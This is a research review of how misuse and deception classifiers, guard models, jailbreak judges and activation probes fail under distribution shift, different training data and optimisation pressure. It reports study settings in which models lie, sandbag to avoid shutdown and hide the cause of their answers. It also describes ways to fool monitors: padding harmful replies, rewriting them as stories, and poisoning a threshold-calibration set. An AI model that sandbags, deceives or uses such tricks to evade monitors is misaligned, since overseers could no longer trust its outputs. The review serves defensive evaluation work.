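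Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's replies, including all three trained on replies from several models. This suggests that the low scores are due to the replies themselves rather than to any one guard's training.

The most likely explanation is that few of Llama 2's replies were harmful, probably because it refused more often than the other generators. A guard with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 84% if half of the replies are harmful, but only 59% if one in ten is, even though its recall and false positive rate haven't changed. The sample also seems to have been tiny, because all nine F1 scores on Llama 2 match simple fractions, such as 4/9 for 44.4% and 12/17 for 70.6%. That would be very unlikely if the set contained hundreds of harmful replies.

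The calibration errors also fit this explanation. Llama Guard had its lowest F1 on Llama 2's responses but also its best calibration, which would be expected if it confidently and correctly classified most of the refusals as safe. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, the stricter of two Aegis versions, had its worst calibration on these responses, which would fit with it flagging many of the refusals.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why a guard might flag a refusal. They replaced replies with a single space and asked three versions of Llama Guard to classify the reply. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after a safe prompt but only 16% to 29% after an unsafe one, so these guards are partly classifying the prompt. When the test prompts are attacks, this leads the guards to flag harmless refusals. A guard will therefore score worse on a generator that refuses often, regardless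 of that generator's writing style.

Training on outputs from several models may still help. WildGuard's F1 never fell below 80, which is good evidence that some guards work well on text from many generators. But WildGuard also differs from Llama Guard in its prompts, labels and base model. The two HarmBench classifiers had an additional advantage because the test replies come from a validation set that HarmBench's developers used when building them.

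### Judges on outputs that another judge has flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that judges used in jailbreak tests do only slightly better than chance. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, four open generators and five attacks (direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and best-of-N). People labelled 6,642 of the outputs, and the researchers compared four judges' verdicts with those labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

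The average accuracy was 57% according to the main text and 53% according to a caption. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, depending on the attack, so changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the outputs. With direct prompting, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

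These figures don't describe how judges perform on ordinary outputs. To save money, the researchers first ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and paid people to label only the outputs it flagged. The harmless outputs in the study are therefore all StrongREJECT's false alarms, which are likely to be harder for other judges to classify too.

Suppose that two judges each catch 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. On 100 harmful and 900 harmless outputs, each judge is right 90% of the time. The first judge flags 90 harmful outputs and 90 harmless ones, and a researcher tests the second judge on only those 180. If the second judge makes the same false alarms as the first but misses harmful outputs independently of it, the second judge is right on 81 of the 180, or 45%. Its accuracy is half what it was on the full set because the researcher used the first judge to choose the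 sample. If its false alarms were also independent, its accuracy on the sample would still be 90%.

The study's results suggest the judges share mistakes. On outputs where the other three judges were all wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. The judges' average score had no clear relationship with the human ratings either.

The paper also seems to have swapped two percentages. It describes 1,437 outputs as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the shares as 78% and 22%. The counts imply that 22% were harmful, which fits the paper's statement that the lowest harm rating was the most common. By those counts, human raters judged nearly four in five of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged to be harmless. They used a broad definition of harm that included partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work in practice. A judge that flags only usable instructions would therefore differ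 from the human labels even if it interpreted every output correctly.

The sample is more representative of two-stage systems like Cunningham and colleagues', whose builders need to know how well the second classifier performs on the first one's false alarms. The study doesn't reliably estimate the accuracy of a judge or classifier that reads everything. It also can't measure how many harmful outputs a judge would catch among those that StrongREJECT missed.

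Its finding about best-of-N is more robust, because it concerns the outputs that a judge flags. In the study, best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and evaluators usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of them. If every reply is harmless but the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it will flag about ten of the 10,000, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success. In one comparison, best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request before declaring success.

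### The same reply in a different style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether style alone matters by changing the style of replies and keeping their content. A language model rewrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies as bullet points, as news and as stories. People then labelled the new versions, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each judge missed.

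| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points for HarmBench on stories, is 12 replies out of 50. WildGuard's increase is only five replies, so its size is very uncertain. But the comparison is much less confounded than one between generators, because the topics, the requests and the share of harmful replies stayed the same.

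When the replies became stories, HarmBench, ShieldGemma and WildGuard missed more harmful replies but raised fewer false alarms. HarmBench's false positive rate, for example, fell from 22% to 14%. These classifiers may have given lower scores to both harmful and harmless text while their thresholds stayed the same. Llama Guard 3's false positive rate instead rose from 12% to 18%. A lower threshold for stories might recover part of HarmBench's lost recall, but its overall accuracy also fell from 83% to 75%, so it may have become worse at telling harmful text from harmless text.

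One weakness is that a rewrite may change more than style. Turning dangerous instructions into a story can make them vaguer, but the yes-or-no label stays the same if the reply is still harmful. Human raters could check for this by scoring how much the rewritten instructions would help someone cause harm.

Padding had a larger effect than style. When Eiras and colleagues appended a long harmless answer to each reply, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful ones, although the harmful text was still there. They chose this change to fool the judges, so the result is weak evidence of average performance on ordinary replies. But it shows that a judge that misses 2% of harmful replies in its usual text can miss 100% of them in text that a person would label the same way.

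### Holding back a whole dataset

Prompts can shift as well as replies. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. These included harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails. Fomin trained probes on the datasets and compared two ways of testing them. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, one dataset is kept for testing and the probe is trained on the others.

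A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four generators, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop in accuracy on individual datasets ranged from about 1 to 25 points, so the average drop is a poor predictor of performance on a new dataset.

This design doesn't hold the classifier strictly fixed, because each held-out dataset requires a new probe. Fomin also pooled the scores from all the probes to calculate one AUROC. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy gaps for single datasets don't have this problem.

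The probes could have learned to recognise datasets, the same confound described earlier for text from two generators. Eleven of the datasets had only one label, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The gap was still 12.5 points on datasets that contained both labels, so one-label test sets aren't the cause. But patterns the probes learned from one-label training sets could still have hurt their performance on the mixed ones. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and balancing the labels, but none closed the gap.

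Existing classifiers also had trouble with these prompts. An earlier abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that two guard models, Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2, and a prompted judge caught only 7% to 37% of indirect attacks on agents. Llama Guard's result is partly due to a difference in policy, because its developers built it to find harmful content, and an instruction to forward someone's search history may contain none.

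### Changing the generator underneath a frozen probe

Updating the generator can cause distribution shift for a probe even when the prompts stay the same, because the update changes the activations that the probe reads.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to simulate a model update, and left the classifiers unchanged. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, while the classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The researchers concluded that companies must retrain such classifiers after every model update.

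The noise was much larger than the paper suggests. It describes the amount that caused the collapse as 2% of the embedding's length, or a rotation of about 1°. But its formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the total length of the noise is

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The embedding has a length of 1, so the noise is about 60% as long as the embedding and rotates it by about 31°.

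Some real updates rotate a model's activations by about 1°. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared base models with versions that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, an angle of at most 1.1°. Tsatsos considered this change too small to be worth testing probes on.

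The noise also differs in structure from a real update. Sahoo and colleagues drew it separately for each text, which scrambles the order of the scores. A real update applies the same new weights to every text, so the embeddings of similar texts probably move in similar ways. They also tried adding one fixed vector to every embedding. By their formula, this changes all the scores of a linear classifier by almost the same amount, so AUROC should have hardly changed, yet they report a similar collapse. Something other than the stated formula may be responsible. They warn that their noise may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of real drift as unknown.

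Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze the probes and thresholds. They then replaced the generator with an updated version and scored the same prompts again. They made 18 such comparisons using 16 public model updates.

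AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one other. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, so that a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1 standard deviation above the new average and flags about 15%. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores, and Shire and Kim needed both the average and the spread to predict most of the new false positive rates.

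This kind of failure is easy to repair. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new generator and moves the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again, which requires no new labels. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored set has to be trustworthy, though. If an attacker replaces 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that score very highly, the threshold rises until the probe flags only those ten, and the probe then catches at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

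Some updates damage the ranking. Shire and Kim cite work by Duan, who found that fine-tuning often lowered the AUROC of frozen probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Qwen models fine-tuned on refusals. Probes transferred from another model changed by only about one AUROC point, while probes trained on the same model degraded more. An operator therefore needs to check both the ranking and the threshold after an update, and checking the ranking requires some labelled harmful prompts.

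### What a fixed classifier can show about cause

If the same classifier makes more errors on one generator's text than on another's, the text is responsible, but the texts usually differ in several ways at once. In *HateBench*, GPT-4's samples contained more profanity than GPT-3.5's, and a smaller share of them were hateful. GPT-4 may also have responded differently to the same two jailbreak prompts. Becker and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models swear even when what they write isn't hateful, so the profanity may have more to do with those prompts than with how GPT-4 normally writes.

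Researchers could test whether profanity explains Perspective's higher false positive rate on GPT-4 by removing the swearing from GPT-4's harmless samples, checking that people still label them harmless, and running Perspective again. If the rate fell from 54% to near the 18.5% on GPT-3.5, profanity would explain most of the difference. Eiras and colleagues' rewriting experiment has this form, as does Shire and Kim's, which keeps the prompts the same and changes only the generator. Both experiments support causal conclusions that a comparison of ten generators' replies can't.

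Researchers can also learn more from existing comparisons by reporting recall and the false positive rate for each generator, instead of only F1. Reporting AUROC as well would show whether a new threshold might be enough.

Even a perfect test of one classifier on text from different sources wouldn't show that on-policy training data fixes the problem, because the training data never varies. Llama Guard was trained on replies from Llama models but did worst on Llama 2, and detectors trained on human posts did better on most generators' text than on people's, so similarity between training and test sources is a poor predictor of performance on its own. A classifier trained on GPT-4's replies might handle swearing better than Perspective does, but so might one trained on any text with plenty of harmless swearing. To find out whether the source matters, researchers have to train otherwise identical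 classifiers on text from different sources and test them all on the same replies.

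## Tests of on-policy and off-policy training data

Much of the research that varies a detector's training data is about lies, not misuse. Lies are harder to label because they depend on what the model believes as well as what it writes, whereas a reviewer can usually tell from the text alone that a reply explains how to make a nerve agent. Effect sizes from lie detection research are therefore a poor guide to how much changing the training data would help or hurt a misuse classifier. But misuse classifiers can fail in the same ways, since any detector can learn the style of its training examples, or its labeller's mistakes, instead of what it is supposed to detect.

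### A detector trained on a model's own lies

Lie detectors often fail on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. One suspected cause was off-policy data, because a detector trained on other models' lies might learn the wrong features. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, tested this using on-policy lies collected from open models.

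The 12 settings put a model under pressure to lie. In one, the model acts as a publicist and denies a client's criminal conviction. In another, a chess-playing model is told in its prompt that it will be shut down if its rating passes 1,200, and it picks a worse move than it could have. In a third, a star marks the correct answer in a series of example questions. The model then chooses a wrong answer that has a star and justifies it without mentioning the star.

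To label the factual lies, the researchers first asked each question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure and counted a contradictory answer as a possible lie. In other settings, the first labels came from signs such as a drop in performance under pressure. GPT-5 then judged the cases using the correct answers, and about a quarter of the labels changed. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

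The researchers fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained each detector on half of the lie types. On those types its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than a prompted Gemma model without fine-tuning. More training didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

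Larger models often did better without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, with a simple prompt, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. It was judging its own lies, which may have been easier to spot than Gemma's, so the comparison isn't exact. Models of all sizes were better at judging whether another AI had lied than whether they had lied themselves.

The settings looked alike in the cases where the fine-tuned detectors transferred. A detector trained on false claims of inability in an ASCII text task also worked on the chess games. Training on factual lies didn't help with role play, and training on other lies hardly helped with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

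The study shows that on-policy training data isn't enough to make a detector work on new types of lie. It doesn't show how much on-policy data helps, because Hopkins and colleagues report no detector trained only on off-policy lies and tested on the same types. They added off-policy examples from older datasets but give no separate result for them. The lies were also on-policy only in the weak sense, since the right model wrote them but under pressures that researchers invented.

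### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues' first explanation is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. The model that follows the star may choose the answer in one process and write the justification in another, which doesn't use the fact that the star mattered. In that case, the detector can't tell whether the answer should be labeled a "lie", because it is a copy of the same model and has no access to the cause either. This problem matters much less for misuse, where the harm is usually in the text.

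Their second explanation is that some of the lies may be unintentional. A model that isn't confident in its answer may change it because of how the user phrased the question. A detector trained on such cases may only learn to recognize agreement. In one setting, where models judged text differently if it was presented as their own, 46% of the labels were unstable under GPT-5's check.

Third, context may change what a model believes. A model playing a publicist may hold different beliefs in that role, so an answer that contradicts its neutral one isn't necessarily a lie. In that case, the detector would learn to recognise a change of context rather than a lie.

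The last two explanations are about labels, and the labels were certainly doubtful. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on between 60% and 100% of examples, depending on the category, with at most ten examples in each. But random mistakes would have had a different effect. Suppose that half of the test texts are lies and that a share η of the labels in each class is wrong at random. AUROC compares one text labelled as a lie with one labelled as true, and even a perfect detector sometimes loses this comparison:

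- Both labels are right with probability (1 − η)², and the detector ranks the pair correctly.
- Exactly one label is wrong with probability 2η(1 − η). Both texts are then really of the same kind, so the detector is right half the time.
- Both labels are wrong with probability η², and the detector ranks the pair the wrong way round.

The best possible AUROC is therefore (1 − η)² + η(1 − η) = 1 − η. If a detector scores 0.95, at most about 5% of its test labels can be randomly wrong. If more were wrong, the errors must have followed a pattern the detector could learn, as in the second and third explanations.

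If reviewers mark every reply that mentions explosives as harmful, a misuse classifier can learn their rule and score very well on a test set they also labelled. On-policy text wouldn't fix this, because the mistakes are in the labels.

### Probes trained on scripted deception

Off-policy or artificial training data sometimes works well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B using two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations, and AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probe caught 95%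 to 99% of the deceptive responses, but the researchers considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

Later results were much worse. A small test in 2026 used the role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging datasets with five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their own dataset, but 0.468 on the other two, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing scored only 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging. Scores that low mean the probes did find a real difference between honest and deceptive text, but the difference ran the opposite way in the new dataset. An operator could fix this by reversing the scores, but would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know that this was necessary.

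Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of three deception datasets scored at least 0.98 on that dataset but between 0.15 and 0.87 on the other two. The 24 cross-dataset scores average about 0.52.

### Labels, tasks or models?

The small test used the same text, labels, and insider trading and sandbagging tasks as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, so differences in labels don't explain why its results differed so much from theirs. The models were different, and the smaller ones processed replies written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so every probe was tested on text from another model. But this mismatch was also present when the probes did well on their own dataset, so it can't be the main cause.

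Model size alone is a doubtful explanation. Kumar's results average about 0.53 for the smallest model and 0.42 for the largest. A separate summary in the paper gives higher averages for the two largest models, but these also fall with size. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that even an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contains a signal that transfers. Probes that read only a few components of the model's activations did nearly as well as probes trained on the target data, provided the components were the right ones. An ordinary probe seems to put too much weight on features specific to its training data. Picking the right components is harder without target labels. When a language model chose them from examples, it closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

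The remaining possible explanations are the training set and something particular to the larger Llama model. The small test didn't include probes trained on contrasting instructions, which were one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two training sets. Kumar did train probes on such contrasts, and they transferred badly, though to different tasks. Training one probe on each dataset with the 70-billion-parameter model and testing it on all the other datasets would help settle the question.

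The disagreement with Hopkins and colleagues could also have other causes. Their settings included flattery and unfaithful reasoning, where people disagree about what counts as a lie, and their detectors answered a question instead of reading activations. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether scripted or on-policy training data is better.

Kumar's work also shows how a wrong label can go unnoticed. In the dataset with contrasting instructions, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled as deceptive may not have contained a lie, because the model gave the correct answer despite being instructed to lie. The probes detected these examples as well as the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. They had apparently learned to detect the instruction, or perhaps a resulting intention to deceive.

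A misuse dataset has the same flaw if its builder labels replies by the prompt that produced them. Some replies to harmful prompts are refusals, and a classifier trained to classify them as harmful will flag a generator's refusals. Reviewers can avoid this by labelling each reply by its content.

Kumar also tested what happens when the model writes in an unusual style, such as that of a pirate or a poet. For the largest model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and the average on four others was 0.983. Most of this recovery came from reading a different layer of the model in the second experiment, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles. The varied training text added about 0.06.

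### Harm classifiers trained on a neighbouring task

Results on harm are more encouraging, at least when the new task is close to the old one. Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models to spot users seeking help with cyberattacks in synthetic chats. They then tested the models, with a new prompt, on spotting unrequested dangerous actions in transcripts of AI coding agents. Training on the chats produced 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on agent transcripts.

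This is a lot of transfer, given that the chats and the transcripts differed in format, in who was misbehaving and in what the misbehaviour looked like. The direct training was a slightly weaker benchmark than it sounds, because its transcripts came from two agent environments and the test used two others. Cyber harm, the most similar of the other training tasks, transferred best.

Cyber data also helped when some agent transcripts were available. Martin and Roger kept the number of transcripts fixed and added more cyber chats, and performance was still improving at 14 chats per transcript. The extra data seems to have taught the model something about classification in general, beyond how to classify cyber chats. Training with one-token answers helped even when the model was allowed to reason before answering, raising its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94.

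Probes behave similarly. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text written by GPT-4o to detect conversations in which a model's output, such as medical advice, could have serious consequences. They tested the probes on existing datasets, most of them natural conversations. Adding 32 labelled examples from these target datasets to the training data improved the probes. Training on both GPT-4o text and target text also worked better than training on target text alone, even with 256 target examples, although the advantage shrank as the number of target examples grew. This fits Ben-David and colleagues' result on mixing source and target text.

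Hopkins and colleagues' detectors did not have this success with related kinds of lies. One possible reason is that an attack on a computer and a dangerous action by an agent share visible signs, such as stolen passwords or disabled logs, whereas a flattering answer and a deliberately bad chess move may share only the model's hidden belief.

### Overflowing and sticking

Martin and Roger found two ways in which a fine-tuned classifier stops following its instructions. They call the first overflowing. For example, a model trained to flag cyber harm, with a prompt only about cyber harm, also started to flag chemical harm and misinformation. The second, which they call sticking, happens when the new text closely resembles the training text, as in the question about French users described earlier.

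Both failures occur because the prompt was always the same during training, so it gave no information about which label was correct, and the model could learn the rule from the examples alone. Overflowing causes false alarms on topics that the policy allows. With sticking, the classifier may keep enforcing the old policy after the operator rewrites the prompt to change it.

The remedy is to also train the model on ordinary instruction-following, so that it still needs to use its prompt. Simply shuffling the two kinds of data together works badly. One experiment had 3,000 classification examples, each with a single token to learn from, and 200,000 instruction examples averaging 4,000 tokens each, so only about one token in 270,000 taught classification.

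Martin and Roger instead did all the classification training before the instruction training. This largely fixed both failures and kept most of the improvement in classification. On their smallest model, giving each classification example 125 times the weight also countered the dilution.

### Evidence on harmful prompts and replies

Few studies directly compare on-policy and off-policy training data for detecting harmful outputs. Kirch and colleagues (2026) compared ways of generating training responses for probes across several behaviours. Checkervarty (2026) reports in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that Kirch and colleagues found the effect of the generation method varied greatly and was largest for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. If that holds for misuse, the source of the training text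 should matter more for a reply whose harm depends on what the user plans to do with it than for explicit instructions to build a weapon.

More evidence exists on whether a probe trained on one collection of harmful prompts can detect those in another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful prompts not used in training, they caught between 0% and 43% of prompts, depending on the model and the training data.

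Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful parts of prompts and keeping the phrasing, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When a language model reworded the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes had relied heavily on how people phrase requests in harmful datasets.

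The near-total loss of recall exaggerates how much the probes' ability to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts had declined. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall even when probes still rank examples well, as in Shire and Kim's tests of model updates. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench without using HarmBench for training. The AUROC, which measures ranking, was about 0.81, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes for that model caught 7.5% or 29% of the HarmBench prompts. David and Fomin also trained on many more datasets, so the choice of metric may explain only part of the difference.

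The result improved to 0.91, without any new training data, when an instruction asked the model to classify the prompt before the probe read its activations. The average gain across datasets was smaller, at most about 4 points. The instruction worked about as well when the classes were called A and B as when they were called malicious and benign.

Checkervarty's own experiment resembles misuse classification because one of its tasks is to detect replies that could harm a person. Four language models wrote training conversations for probes on Gemma-3-27B. Probes trained on 590 synthetic examples scored between 0.86 and 0.91 on four test sets, while probes trained on text from the same sources as the test sets scored at least 0.98. The choice of which model wrote the synthetic text made little difference.

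Much of the shortfall came from one test set, which contrasted ordinary chats with red-team attempts. With the more detailed of the two generation prompts, the synthetic probes averaged 0.74 on that set and about 0.94 on the other three. The study also has no training set written by Gemma, so it measures the value of matching the source of the conversations, which is broader than matching the generator.

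### Matching the generator, the harm and the labels

People who say a classifier needs on-policy data may mean that its training text should come from the right generator, that the text should contain the right types of harm, or that the labels should be correct. Using text from live use usually improves the first two together, but doesn't by itself make the labels more accurate.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) varied the source model and the answer length separately, though they were detecting made-up facts rather than misuse. They had several models answer the same kinds of question, then trained a detector inside Mistral-Small-24B on either Mistral's own answers or those of Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.02. In another experiment, training on short trivia answers and testing on long ones lowered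 AUROC by about 0.10 compared with training on long answers. Training on long answers and testing on short ones lowered it by less than 0.05.

Changing the type of content seems to make harmful replies harder to detect too. Checkervarty trained probes on real examples of one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds.

| Study | What differed between training and test | Approximate loss of AUROC |
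|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | The generator | 0.02 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Short answers in training, long ones in the test | 0.10 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | The type of lie | 0.20–0.25 |
| Checkervarty | The kind of conversation with a harmful reply | 0.25 |

The tasks in the table differ too much to compare rows exactly, and a detector of made-up facts may depend less on writing style than a misuse classifier does. But the results give a company some reason to check whether its training data covers the right kinds of harm before replacing another model's text with text from its own model. For example, a misuse classifier trained on another chatbot's replies about chemical weapons may catch chemical misuse better than one trained on the company's own chatbot's replies about fraud.

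The table omits the effect of bad labels because these experiments can't measure it well. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label their data. Its labels matched a person's on 84% of 50 items. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the model found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged facts. The same process labelled the training and test data, so a detector that reproduced the labeller's errors would have scored higher for doing so. Measuring the effect of label quality requires a test set labelled more carefully than the training set.

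Correct labels can also teach a classifier the wrong rule if they correlate with which model wrote the reply. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that builders of guard models often take harmless replies from models that refuse and harmful replies from models without safety training, so nearly all refusals of harmful prompts in two widely used datasets are labeled harmless.

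To test directly how on-policy data affects misuse classifiers, researchers could give the same harmful and harmless prompts to two generators and have the same reviewers label the replies without knowing which generator wrote them. They would train one classifier on each set, with equal numbers of harmful replies, and test both on new replies from the first generator. Repeating the test with a type of harm left out of training would show whether the generator or the type of harm matters more. It would be hard to get enough harmful replies from a generator that usually refuses. Jailbreaks can produce them, but they also influence what the generator writes, and a classifier may learn to recognise the jailbreaks.

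## Experiments in which text is selected or trained against a classifier

In the tests described so far, the classifier did not influence the text it classified. It does when an operator uses it to filter a generator's output or trains the generator to score better on it. Researchers have measured the effect under weak pressure, where a classifier discards some text, and under strong pressure, where thousands of training steps push a generator towards higher scores. Only the first experiment below, from 2021, tested a harm classifier. The others tested scorers of answer quality or cheating, so they show how a scorer can fail under pressure, but not how often a misuse classifier would fail.

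### Cleaning a model with a toxicity classifier

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked with a 1.4-billion-parameter model that continued passages of web text. They made it less toxic in three ways, separately and together:

- They scored the training documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
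- They filtered the output with a second classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations, stopped when one scored below 0.01, and otherwise returned the one with the lowest score.
- They steered the model while it wrote, using a small linear classifier on its activations.

People then rated 300 continuations from each version, with at least three raters per continuation. High Perspective scores had become rare, so the researchers oversampled high-scoring text and corrected for this in the averages.

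Human raters also found the cleaned text less toxic, but Perspective's scores often agreed less with the raters after the cleaning. In the table, a prompt counts as flagged if Perspective gave at least one of 25 continuations a score above 0.5. The correlations compare each classifier's scores with human ratings, and 1 would mean perfect agreement on the ranking.

| Cleaning | Toxic prompts flagged | Perspective's correlation with people | Second classifier's correlation with people |
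|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter (0.05) | 24% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 29% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 5% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 0.49 | 0.60 |

After strong cleaning, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Welbl and colleagues show seven high-scoring examples from the model with both filters, most of them harmless passages about subjects such as beer, seafood and music. Five contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. Mentions of gay people were another common cause. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter.

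Part of this would happen even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, because precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. If a classifier catches 80% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, reducing the toxic share from 10% to 1% lowers the classifier's precision from 82% to 29%.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether filtering reduces the selecting classifier's agreement with people more than another classifier's. When Perspective filtered the training documents, its correlation with people fell by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for the second classifier. This is consistent with a filter keeping the text it misjudges. But when the second classifier filtered the output, its correlation rose slightly and Perspective's fell. Adding steering to both filters brought Perspective's correlation back to 0.49, though the sample for that version had only three continuations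 in the top quarter of Perspective's scale. With 300 continuations per version, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.05.

The classifier's mistakes also affected what the generator could write. The strictest training filter made the model about as bad at predicting text in general as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The decline was larger for text about some minority groups and for tweets in African-American English. Perspective also continued to rate the model's responses to those tweets as more toxic than its responses to tweets in white-aligned English. At least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for 22% of the African-American English tweets and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters saw no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large as the averages.

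These results are old and come from a small model and classifiers trained on comments, so they are weak evidence about current guard models. The problem they show still matters for collecting training data. An engineer who used the cleaned model's still-flagged outputs as examples of toxic text would have on-policy data in which most of the "toxic" labels were wrong.

### Measuring optimisation against a proxy

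Training a generator against a scorer pushes its text towards high scores much more strongly than filtering does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people choose between pairs of answers, and a scorer called a reward model is trained to predict their choices. The developer then trains the generator to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models usually score overall quality rather than harm, but they are similar classifiers, often language models that output a single number.

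It would be very expensive to have people rate the answers at every stage of such training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a large reward model stand in for people. The experiment had four steps:

1. A generator wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. A "gold" scorer with 6 billion parameters marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
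3. Smaller "proxy" scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices. The researchers kept back 10% of the pairs for testing.
4. The researchers optimised the generator's answers for the proxy's score and measured what happened to the gold score.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, a fixed generator writes *n* answers and the system returns the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the generator's weights change step by step so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

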